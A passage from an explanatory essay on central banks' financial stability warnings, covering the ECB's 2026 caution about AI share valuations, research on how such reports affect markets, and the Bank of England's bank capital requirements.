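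The European Central Bank had used similar language eight days earlier. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) described AI share prices as dependent on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the bank's warning that a change in the story investors tell about AI "could trigger an abrupt market repricing". Companies in the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value that same week, then recovered part of it. The drop is little evidence that the bank foresaw it, because a warning that repricing "could" happen would have been just as accurate in a quiet week.

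A vague warning gives traders nothing definite to act on, and it is less likely to start a run than a statement about a particular bank. But nobody can tell whether vague warnings are accurate. If a central bank put the chance of a crisis at 10 per cent every year for forty years, the public could at least check whether there had been about four crises.

Vague warnings can still move markets. Benjamin Born, Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher (2014) studied reports and speeches on financial stability from 37 central banks. The reports significantly affected share prices and tended to reduce market volatility.

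The Bank of England protects against a crash through capital requirements for banks, which do not depend on investors reacting to its reports. Its benchmark is that major banks should have Tier 1 capital, the money best able to absorb losses, equal to around 13 per cent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The requirement includes a buffer that the Bank can release in a downturn. These figures depend on an uncertain judgement of how large the banks' losses could be. In December 2025, the Bank lowered its benchmark from 14 per cent. On the day of its November warning, it also announced a consultation on reducing some requirements.
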